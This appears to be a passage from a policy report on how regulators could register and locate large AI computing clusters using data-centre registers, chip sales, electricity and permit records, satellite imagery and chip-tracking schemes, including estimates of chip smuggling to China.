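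The duty to register fits best with the cluster's operator, the company that controls its hardware and network. Similarly, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1929* places the duty on the person operating the mine, and operators also name the property's owner and the host or lessor on the registration form. The EU also asks for both owner and operator, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2024).

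Building owners could be required to file a second, shorter report naming every tenant that uses more than 10 megawatts. An operator that failed to register would still appear in its landlord's report. This wouldn't help where one company owns the building and operates the cluster. Cloud companies could keep records of their largest customers and hand them over when they receive a legal notice. The regulator could then trace a model to a cluster without making every customer file.

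Texas also has a register that data centers have a reason to join, because it covers projects with a tax exemption. The Texas Comptroller of Public Accounts' *Data Centers in Texas* lists separate registration numbers for each project's owner, occupant and operator, even where one company has all three roles. An AI register could copy this format. Offering a benefit would attract operators who might otherwise put off filing, but not those who wanted to stay unknown.

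### How many European data centers filed

In the EU's first reporting round, in 2024, 770 data centers submitted reports. The European Commission's study calculated a response rate of 35 percent, based on an estimated total of 2,199 data centers. The researchers took most of their estimates from Data Center Map, a commercial website where operators list themselves voluntarily, and added figures from national associations and other sources.

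That rate could be far from the true one. The researchers couldn't find out how many of the 2,199 sites were above 500 kilowatts, and only 608 of the 770 filers were above that size. The filing rate would be about 61 percent if 1,000 of the estimated sites were large enough to owe a report, and 28 percent if all 2,199 were. The estimate may also leave out company data centers that never advertise space, which would make the true rate lower.

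Germany shows how much the result depends on the estimate. The European figures include 335 German data centers. Germany also has its own register, which opened in July 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Information obligations for data centre operators* (2024). The first two estimates below are from different parts of the Commission's study, and the third is from the German economy ministry, as reported by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

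| Estimate of German data centers | Number | Share that filed |
|---|---|---|
| Study's country comparison | 456 | 73% |
| Commercial directory | 529 | 63% |
| Ministry's estimate of those above the 300-kilowatt threshold | About 1,000 | 34% |

Of the three figures, only the ministry's matches the German legal threshold, so 34 percent may be the most realistic rate.

The choice of estimate also affects the more serious suspicion that the biggest consumers of electricity did not file. The Green Web Foundation's *An E.E.D. update* notes that the German filers reported using 4.6 terawatt-hours in 2023, while the ministry put the whole sector's use at 20 terawatt-hours in 2024. The foundation, which campaigns for a fossil-free internet, assumed that about 70 percent of operators had filed, and concluded that the missing 30 percent used about three quarters of the electricity and therefore included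 the biggest consumers.

The ministry's count of sites offers a simpler explanation for much of this gap. If 335 sites used 4.6 terawatt-hours and the other 665 used the same average amount per site, all 1,000 would have used about 13.7 terawatt-hours. The ministry's total also includes smaller IT installations that don't have to report, which could account for much of the remaining 6.3. Some very large sites may still be missing, but the totals don't prove that any are.

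In the Netherlands the foundation could look at individual sites, because the government published the filings with confidential figures removed. It found no report for a large Google data center north of Amsterdam, although Google describes the site on its website. Research by Leitmotiv, which the foundation summarises, found that many Dutch facilities hadn't reported and that disclosure was particularly low among those with American and British owners. A regulator would need to ask the owners of sites like these why they hadn't filed, and have the power to act on the answer, but it wouldn't need to detect the sites.

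### Why the others did not file

The European Commission's study attributes part of the shortfall to governments. No member state could say how many data centers it had. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late. Ireland struggled to set up a collection system, and only 18 of its estimated 123 data centers appear in the results. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* (2025) shows that Ireland was still writing the directive's reporting duty into national law that spring, although operators already had to report under a separate EU regulation.

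Six countries, including Czechia, had no usable filings. Their national systems may have failed to collect or forward the reports, so the missing filings are not proof that every operator there ignored the law.

Some operators also lacked data about their tenants' servers or had promised to keep it confidential, and others filed late or couldn't get the bulk upload to work. These problems suggest that many operators knew about the duty and found it hard to fulfil. However, the researchers didn't ask a sample of non-filers. They contacted associations and authorities in countries with few or no filings and received one reply, which they couldn't use because it gave only ranges. So the study can't show how many operators were unaware of the rule, and it was unlikely to identify anyone who was hiding.

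The filings that did arrive contained gaps and errors. Of the 85 Dutch filers, 31 appear to have left out their installed power, the figure that determines whether they had to file. Across the EU, filers reported an average of 17 megawatts of installed IT power, but their electricity use averaged only 2.3 megawatts. A few probably entered watts as kilowatts. A regulator using a power threshold should compare the reported capacity with electricity bills before relying on it.

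### The American survey that miners stopped

In January 2024 the U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) announced a mandatory monthly survey of cryptocurrency mines. According to its report *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), staff had identified 137 facilities from trade publications, company accounts, news reports, internet searches and miners' letters to members of Congress. They knew the maximum power of 101 of these, totaling 10,275 megawatts, but had both the location and the capacity of only 52.

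The list was almost certainly incomplete. Mines range from single workstations to large data centers, and their owners can move the equipment in containers to wherever electricity is cheap. The survey would have given the agency better figures for the mines it knew about but would not by itself have found the others.

The agency had used an emergency procedure to avoid the usual public consultation. On 22 February, a day before the first replies were due, the Texas Blockchain Council and the mining company Riot Platforms sued. They argued that the agency had invented the urgency, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024). The next day, a court ordered the agency to stop requiring answers from the two plaintiffs and the council's members. The agency then withdrew the survey and agreed to destroy every reply it had received, so nobody can calculate a response rate.

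These miners knew about the survey and disputed it openly. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the council also objected to questions about proprietary data. The agency planned a second survey with a proper consultation, but it had not tried again by April 2026. It avoided a few months of consultation and lost more than two years of data as a result. An AI regulator would probably face similar lawsuits, because operators of large clusters can afford good lawyers. It should therefore have clear authority in statute before it sends the first form.

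### The Texas mining register

Texas had that authority. Its statute required mines to register, and the Public Utility Commission gave those already operating until 1 February 2025 to do so. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that mines must renew their registration every year. The rule covers mines with a total load above 75 megawatts if the operator can choose to interrupt at least 10 percent of that load, for example when electricity prices rise.

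The mining company MARA opposed much of the proposal. It said that requiring existing mines to register was retroactive, and asked the commission to remove most of the questions about each site, including the landlord's identity and the previous year's peak load. The commission kept most of those questions because it and ERCOT needed the answers to identify and contact mines and to understand how their demand for power would grow. The commission also asked for every business name an operator used. Officials had found it hard to tell when a mine changed owners, and the names would let them quickly check whether a company they had come across was already registered.

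An association of industrial electricity users suggested requiring electricity sellers to tell customers above 50 megawatts about the register. This would have resembled the notices that chemical suppliers can print on invoices, and it would have reached operators who had missed the news. The commission refused, partly because the rule didn't otherwise apply to the sellers. It also thought customers of this size were sophisticated enough to keep up with new laws themselves.

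That assumption is reasonable for the largest AI clusters. Fifty thousand H100s would have cost more than a billion dollars, and a company that can spend that much has lawyers who read regulations. It is more plausible that an operator doesn't know the rule near the European thresholds, which a university or hospital could reach with a few hundred chips. With a high threshold, fewer operators would therefore be unaware that they had to register, and a larger share of those that failed to do so would be disputing the rule or hiding.

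It is hard to check how well the Texas register works, because the commission's order doesn't estimate how many mines should register and the public can't see the register. Reporters asked the commission for information on mines' power use, and in May 2025 the state attorney general's office ruled that the commission hadn't justified withholding it as a terrorism risk. The commission responded by suing, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Operators of AI clusters will have the same worries about secrecy. A statute could reassure them by protecting site details, while requiring the regulator to publish how many clusters it expected to register and how many did.

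The penalty for not registering is a fine, and an unregistered mine can keep operating. The law also appears not to cover mines that generate all their own power, because it applies to operators with a contract for retail electricity. An AI law with the same wording might fail to cover a cluster that runs entirely on its own gas turbines.

None of these registers provides evidence of operators who hid, partly because the Europeans and the EIA built their lists of expected sites largely from directories, news reports and what operators published about themselves. A cluster that its operator kept out of all these sources would be missing from both the expected total and the filings, so it would not affect the response rate.

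## Finding unregistered clusters from chip, power and building records

An operator who does not know about a registration rule, or keeps putting off the form, still has to buy chips, arrange a power supply and find a building. Each step leaves a record with somebody else. A regulator can check these records against its register, much as a chemical authority checks permits against declarations, and write to the operators missing from the register.

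| Record | Who holds it | When it appears | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and server sales | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | A few months before the chips run | Chips that a company designs for itself, and resales |
| Customs entries and export licences | Customs, export control office | At or before shipment | Domestic deliveries, and moves after arrival |
| Grid connection requests | Electricity company, grid operator | Usually before construction | Sites that generate their own power |
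| Electricity accounts | Electricity company | Once the site draws power | Tenants who share a landlord's meter |
| Planning permits | Local government | Before construction | Chips that go into an existing building |
| Generator permits | Air quality regulator | Before installation | Exempt generators |
| Tax incentives | State or local government | Often before construction | Operators that don't apply |
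| Cloud and colocation contracts | Cloud company or landlord | Before or long after the chips arrive | Operators that use their own building and chips |

The early records give a regulator plenty of time. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that large AI sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. But the early records describe plans that may change, so officials need a later record to confirm that a cluster exists.

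### Chip sales and customs entries

Very few companies supply advanced AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia alone shipped chips with the computing power of 2.96 million H100s, which Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts at 65.5 percent of the total for the five main suppliers. Google shipped the equivalent of 976,000, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei 579,000 between them. (Analysts use the H100-equivalent, based on the H100's top speed on 8-bit numbers, as a common unit for different chips.)

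A regulator could therefore start with five companies' sales ledgers, but these won't always name the cluster's operator. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and other distributors, according to the *Methodology* that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, uses to estimate who owns AI chips. Nvidia's invoice may show only the server maker, and officials would have to ask that company where it delivered the finished machines. Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design, so chips providing about 25% of that quarter's computing power were not sold to an outside customer.

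Industry totals can't replace the customer lists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates shipments from company accounts, prices and media reports, and most of its 90 percent ranges run from about two-thirds of the central figure to about 1.5 times that figure. Even a 10 percent error in the total for that quarter would be about 450,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster that just reached the revoked American executive order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about 50,500, so an error of that size could hide about nine such clusters.

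Most of the chips belong to companies that nobody has to search for. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. An operator unaware of the rule is more likely to be among the owners of the other 29 percent. If those owners also received 29 percent of the last quarter's shipments, they got about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in three months, enough for 25 clusters at the threshold.

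Customs records matter most in countries that import all their AI chips. They name the importer, but the commodity code is even less helpful than it is for chemicals, because the Harmonized System puts servers under a heading that covers all kinds of computers. Officials would have to search the descriptions for chip models, or look for shipments with an unusually high value per kilogram. An export licence identifies the chip and the intended user more precisely, but only some exports need a licence, and the exporter may ship less than the licence allows.

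None of these records shows what the buyer does with the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without a know-your-customer scheme, in which suppliers must check and record who their customers are. To enforce a registration rule, a regulator needs to know only the cluster's size, location and operator. A server maker's delivery address is probably the best lead in the chain for that purpose.

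### Electricity records

The United States has no complete set of electricity figures for individual data centers. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimated national use from equipment shipments and models of how much power each device needs. This method works for a national total, but officials can't use it to locate a particular building.

The EIA has begun to collect better data through voluntary pilots. It identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and asked each to report on at least one data center, so a company with ten could leave out nine (EIA, 2026). Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centers.

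On 27 November the EIA proposed an annual survey of data centers of 1 megawatt or more. It expects about 1,400 filers and will take comments until 26 January 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The responses would be a useful list to compare with an AI register. But like the abandoned survey of cryptocurrency mines, the survey would reach only sites the agency already knew about, and an operator who overlooks the register may also overlook the survey.

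Reports from electricity companies don't depend on the cluster's operator paying attention. The Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) describes two US examples. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load register. On 1 December Congress passed a bill that would have the Energy Information Administration (EIA) add computing sites to Form 861, an existing electricity survey.

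Requests to connect to the grid give earlier warning than electricity accounts. But in Texas they far exceed what developers are likely to build, and a developer can ask several utilities for power before choosing one site. Officials could wait to investigate most requests until the developer pays for equipment or the utility starts work on a substation.

Some very large sites barely appear in grid records. At least three of the seven American sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, will use on-site gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The energy data company Cleanview found that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's cluster in Memphis, gets all its power from gas turbines at a separate site in Southaven, Mississippi. A search of utility accounts in Tennessee could therefore miss one of the largest AI clusters in the world, and its gas supplier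 would be a better source.

### Permits, tax agreements and contracts

Nearly every large data center has backup diesel generators, which in the United States normally need an air quality permit. The application often gives the site's address, its owner, the planned number of buildings and the size of each generator. The files are scattered across many sources. For California alone, Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* draws on local air districts, state energy commission cases and a database of environmental reviews.

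Southaven shows that a permit alone can mislead an official about which generators are on a site, even when the total capacity it lists is roughly right. In March 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator issued a permit for 41 permanent generators with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. By mid-May the operator had installed none of them. Using satellite images, Cleanview counted an estimated 59 other turbines, with a capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. The regulator treated these mobile units as exempt.

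A tax agreement can name the company behind a project and describe what it plans to build. Epoch AI used one for the Goodnight data center, which the developer Crusoe is building in Texas. Tax offices are useful partners because operators go to them voluntarily to seek incentives, but a small operator may not qualify, and some places offer no incentives.

Contracts help officials work out who operates a cluster, which often isn't obvious from the building. SoftBank will own the hardware at two Stargate sites and Oracle at the other five, while OpenAI will use all seven. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* identifies ByteDance only as a possible owner of the chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. But a contract may be signed long after a cluster opens. Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, and according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic didn't agree to rent all the cluster's capacity until May 2026.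 A regulator that waited for a large cloud contract would have found the cluster almost two years after it opened.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures large sites

Epoch AI combines many of these records in a public database of large AI data centers. It has no power to demand information, so its results give some idea of what a regulator could find from public evidence alone.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database starts with company announcements, news reports, social media, other databases and its own earlier list of chip clusters. When these sources give only a town or county, researchers search satellite images of the area or use AI tools to look for a permit with a precise address. For example, after *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site they already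 knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

To tell a data center from a warehouse, the researchers look for three things together: cooling units, which appear as boxes with fans on top; backup generators, which appear as rows of plain rectangles beside the building; and a substation, which appears as a grey yard full of electrical equipment. In China the substation is often inside a building. Free, low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and new roofs, but to count the fans, researchers need images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

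The number, type and size of the cooling units give an estimate of the site's power:

- IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

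At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

The cooling tower model doesn't work for every site. When researchers applied it to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The equipment was actually air-cooled condensers. The model also doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

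The researchers compare the result with permits, company statements and chip counts where they can. For Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147. They also look for signs that a building is running. At a Huawei site in China, these included blurred colours on the spinning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

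Company statements also need checking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with images of the site. In April 2025 the developer said the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

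### How accurate and complete the database is

Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of reference figures drawn from other evidence, such as chip counts. The researchers had adjusted the model using those same figures, so it may do worse on a new site. Manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

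Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. These are the largest:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power, megawatts | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
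| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

The order is uncertain because Colossus 2 leads New Carlisle by only 20 percent. The order also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. It also listed a projected capacity of 2,263 megawatts for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028.

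Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46 percent of the world's installed AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It compares the sites it has found with its estimate of all the chips sold, and the range is wide partly because both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives the September share as 44 percent, across 86 sites. Adding 13 more sites raised the share by only two points while the world's total kept growing.

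Some of the missing half may be outside Epoch AI's scope rather than hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024 and those that will stay below about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It also says some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or existing databases, and that smaller sites could add up to a lot of computing power.

The method is therefore better at measuring a site than at discovering one. The FAS report likewise describes satellite images as poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look generic and smaller ones may occupy existing premises. Recent high-resolution images also cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which is too much for searching a whole country. A regulator could first get addresses from electricity companies and server makers, then buy images of those places.

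### From a site's power to its chips

Suppose an electricity company reports an unregistered site with a contracted peak of 100 megawatts. The operator isn't one of the large cloud companies, so officials use a peak PUE of 1.4. They also need to know how much power each chip uses, including its share of the server's power.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, takes its chip and power figures from the document SpaceX filed before selling shares to the public. The company reported about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors with about 210 megawatts of computing power, or 1.91 kilowatts per chip. A second group of 110,000 newer GB300 processors used 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI interprets these figures as the power of the AI servers and adds 14 percent for other computing equipment.

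For GB200s, the calculation has three steps:

1. 100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 = 71.4 megawatts of IT power
2. 71.4 megawatts ÷ 1.14 = 62.7 megawatts for the AI servers
3. 62.7 megawatts ÷ 1.91 kilowatts = about 32,800 chips

In one representative power budget that the chip maker NVIDIA examined, about 60 percent of a site's power went to AI computing. That would be 60 megawatts here, or about 31,400 chips, which is similar to the earlier estimate.

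Each GB200 in this count is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the site has about 83,000 H100-equivalents and a top speed of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The operator would have had to report it under the executive order. If officials had estimated the IT power from cooling equipment, a 1.4-fold error could put their chip count anywhere from 23,400 to 46,000, but even 23,400 chips would exceed the threshold.

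The type of chip matters more. The next table applies the computing power per megawatt at three other sites to the same 71.4 megawatts. The figure for the first site comes from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, and the other two sites are the Chinese ones run by VNET and Huawei.

| If the chips are like those at | H100-equivalents | Operations per second | Above 10²⁰? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first group | 83,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
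| Google Omaha | 60,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Yes |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 40,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁰ | No |
| Huawei Horinger | 34,000 | 0.7 × 10²⁰ | No |

When Epoch AI doesn't know the type of chip, it infers the type from the owner's recent purchases. A regulator that doesn't know who owns the chips can't do this, so it should ask for the model before arguing about the megawatts. Officials also have to check what counts as one unit in sales records. Strictly speaking, a GB200 is a pair of chips, but the industry often uses the name for one of the two. Misreading an order could double or halve the estimate.

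A cluster at the threshold of 50,500 H100-equivalents, if built with GB200s, needs about 43 megawatts of IT power, or 52 to 61 megawatts for the whole site. PJM's 50-megawatt register would just include such a cluster. The Texas mining threshold of 75 megawatts and Epoch AI's usual limit of 100 megawatts would be too high.

Electricity bills also need a correction, because they show a site's consumption, not its capacity. Data centers in Epoch AI's database typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site that averages 70 megawatts over the year could therefore have a capacity of 88 to 117 megawatts.

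### Other sites with the same reading

The 100-megawatt site might contain no AI cluster. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, counted 403 very large American data centers with an average capacity of about 40 megawatts. Such sites run online shops, social networks and ordinary cloud services as well as AI. If the 100-megawatt building held only standard servers, the electricity company's figures could be the same, but the building would contain none of the estimated 32,800 AI chips.

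Cooling can sometimes distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. At Horinger, two of the three zones have enough cooling for AI and the third doesn't. But a building that mixes AI with other work may have an amount of cooling somewhere in between, and the standard Amazon design shows that a building without visible fans may still contain AI chips.

A cryptocurrency mine could produce the same reading. A mine that can shut down when electricity prices rise has less need for backup generators, so a site without any may be a mine. This is weak evidence, since an AI operator may also skip generators to save money. Equipment purchases are better evidence, because mining machines and AI servers are different products that usually come from different suppliers.

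A Bitcoin mine can also become an AI cluster without a new grid connection, and its electricity records might not change when the AI servers arrive. *AI Data Centers*, a page for investors in mining companies, lists Core Scientific and IREN among the former Bitcoin miners that have moved into AI. If officials have ruled out a site because it was a mine, they should ask again each year what it is used for and watch for deliveries of AI servers to its address.

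Some sites have more power than their chips need. SpaceX plans to build more power and cooling equipment than it can fill with chips at first, because the chips cost far more than the infrastructure, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*. An estimate of such a site's chips based on its fans or turbines would be too high until the remaining chips arrived.

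Officials can settle most of these cases by sending a short letter to ask which chips the site has, how many, and whether one network connects them. They need the last answer because they can't tell from power use whether a building contains one large cluster or several small ones.

### Fewer and larger than chemical plants

Large AI clusters are clearly easier to find than OCPFs in some ways. States have declared thousands of OCPFs, while Epoch AI's 99 sites may hold almost half the world's AI computing power. A large cluster needs chips from one of a handful of designers and as much electricity as a small city, whereas an OCPF can buy common raw materials from hundreds of suppliers and look like any other factory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that a large cluster's massive chillers are also hard to hide.

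These advantages shrink as the registration threshold falls. A cluster of 400 H100s draws about 600 kilowatts including cooling, which is a normal load for an office block or a hospital. A regulator looking for clusters of that size would have many ordinary sites to check and few visible clues, like a chemical authority looking for small solvent makers. It would have to rely mainly on server makers' customer lists.

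Chips are also easier to move than a chemical plant. The 32,800 chips in the example would fit in about 456 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. An owner can sell them to another company when newer models arrive, and the original seller's records would still list the first buyer. Electricity records might reveal the new site, since it would need enough power and cooling for the chips, but a buyer who split the racks among several existing data centers could be hard to detect. The regulator could ask every registered operator that retires many chips where they went, and require dealers in used servers to keep the same records as the original sellers.

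A company can rent a cluster in another country without importing any servers, so customs and electricity records in its own country won't show the cluster. The regulator in the country where the hardware is located can still find the cluster and register its operator, but has to ask the cloud company who is using the cluster. The user's own government may have to ask that regulator for the same information.

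## Searching for clusters whose operators hide them

A regulator can find a cluster whose operator merely neglected to register it by comparing lists, because other people hold accurate records of it. An operator who wants to hide a cluster tries to make those records false or misleading. The buyer named on the invoice may be a firm that doesn't use the servers, and the electricity account may describe another kind of business. Normal-looking records are therefore weak evidence that there is no cluster. The regulator needs evidence that the operator can't easily control, such as the heat a building gives off or testimony from someone who has worked inside.

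The available search methods also depend on who is hiding the cluster. If a company hides it from its own government, officials can still question the landlord, the bank and the electricity supplier, and can ask a court for a warrant. If a government hides the cluster, or protects the company that runs it, the officials with those powers are part of the concealment, and another government has to search from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the outside government can use few methods alone. It can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs access to the airspace to fly aircraft and the electricity company's cooperation to monitor power use.

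### How many chips have gone missing

The best evidence on deliberate concealment comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and a black market has developed in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) totals the public allegations from 2024 and 2025 at about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of that. Prosecutors and journalists made most of these allegations, and few have been proven in court.

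Epoch AI then estimated unreported smuggling in two ways. First, it took the known cases, allowed for false allegations and failed deliveries, and scaled up the result using an assumed detection rate, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced a median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

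The first calculation depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI used a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, guided partly by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 percent as at 80 percent.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period to the end of 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

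660,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 13 clusters at the revoked American executive order's threshold of about 50,500. Some of the chips probably went into much smaller installations, since one seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. The chips are also not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal in China, so a buyer there may be hiding them only from the American government.

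Cases have continued through 2026. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over the alleged smuggling of servers worth more than $300 million. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving apparently legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit through Southeast Asia.

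A regulator that relies on sales ledgers also has to consider whether it can trust the people who keep them. Taiwan has reportedly indicted Nvidia employees over exports of AI servers (Dent, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, 2026). In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the US Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of smuggling (ChinaTechNews.com, *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). Their letter does not establish what the company knew.

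Chips can also become hard to track without being smuggled. FDD (2026), another Washington research institute, found it unclear how many chips the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies had bought through an enforcement gap. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned firms in the United States had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

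### Following chips from the factory to the building

Chip accounting is meant to prevent such gaps. The manufacturer gives every chip a serial number, each owner reports when it passes the chip on, and inspectors compare the reports with the chips on site. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments track every chip and normally refuse transfers to buyers outside the system.

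Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it had traced to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't always show which building it is in.

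Megaspeed, for example, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's count of the company's equipment found about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. This comparison, which resembles a mass balance at a chemical plant, left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. It doesn't show where they went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

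BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counts boxes could miss this kind of deception, so it is safer to switch on a random sample of servers and read the serial numbers from the chips themselves.

Location checks could cover the time between inspections. A computer at a known place sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An operator can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear nearer.

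This can confirm that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. A chip that isn't connected to the internet doesn't respond, and officials then have to find out whether its owner has scrapped it, stored it or moved it. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a register of chip locations, but no such international register exists yet.

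### Heat and power

A cluster that is missing from every record still gives off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how much the physical trace shrinks for smaller clusters.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of spotting it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for so small a building | Good, unless somebody hides it |
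| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Poor |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatt | A few ordinary outdoor units; the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from one study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software on satellite images. The software recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study can't establish the smallest detectable size, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research. None of these figures accounts for deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if operators try to hide their clusters, nobody can rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

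If officials already suspect a building, its electricity use may show what the computers are doing. Chips that train a model together tend to work and pause in step, so their power use rises and falls rhythmically. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested ways of recognising training from five-minute power measurements, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Most of the concealment strategies it examined failed to prevent detection, and those that hampered it made training slower or less efficient.

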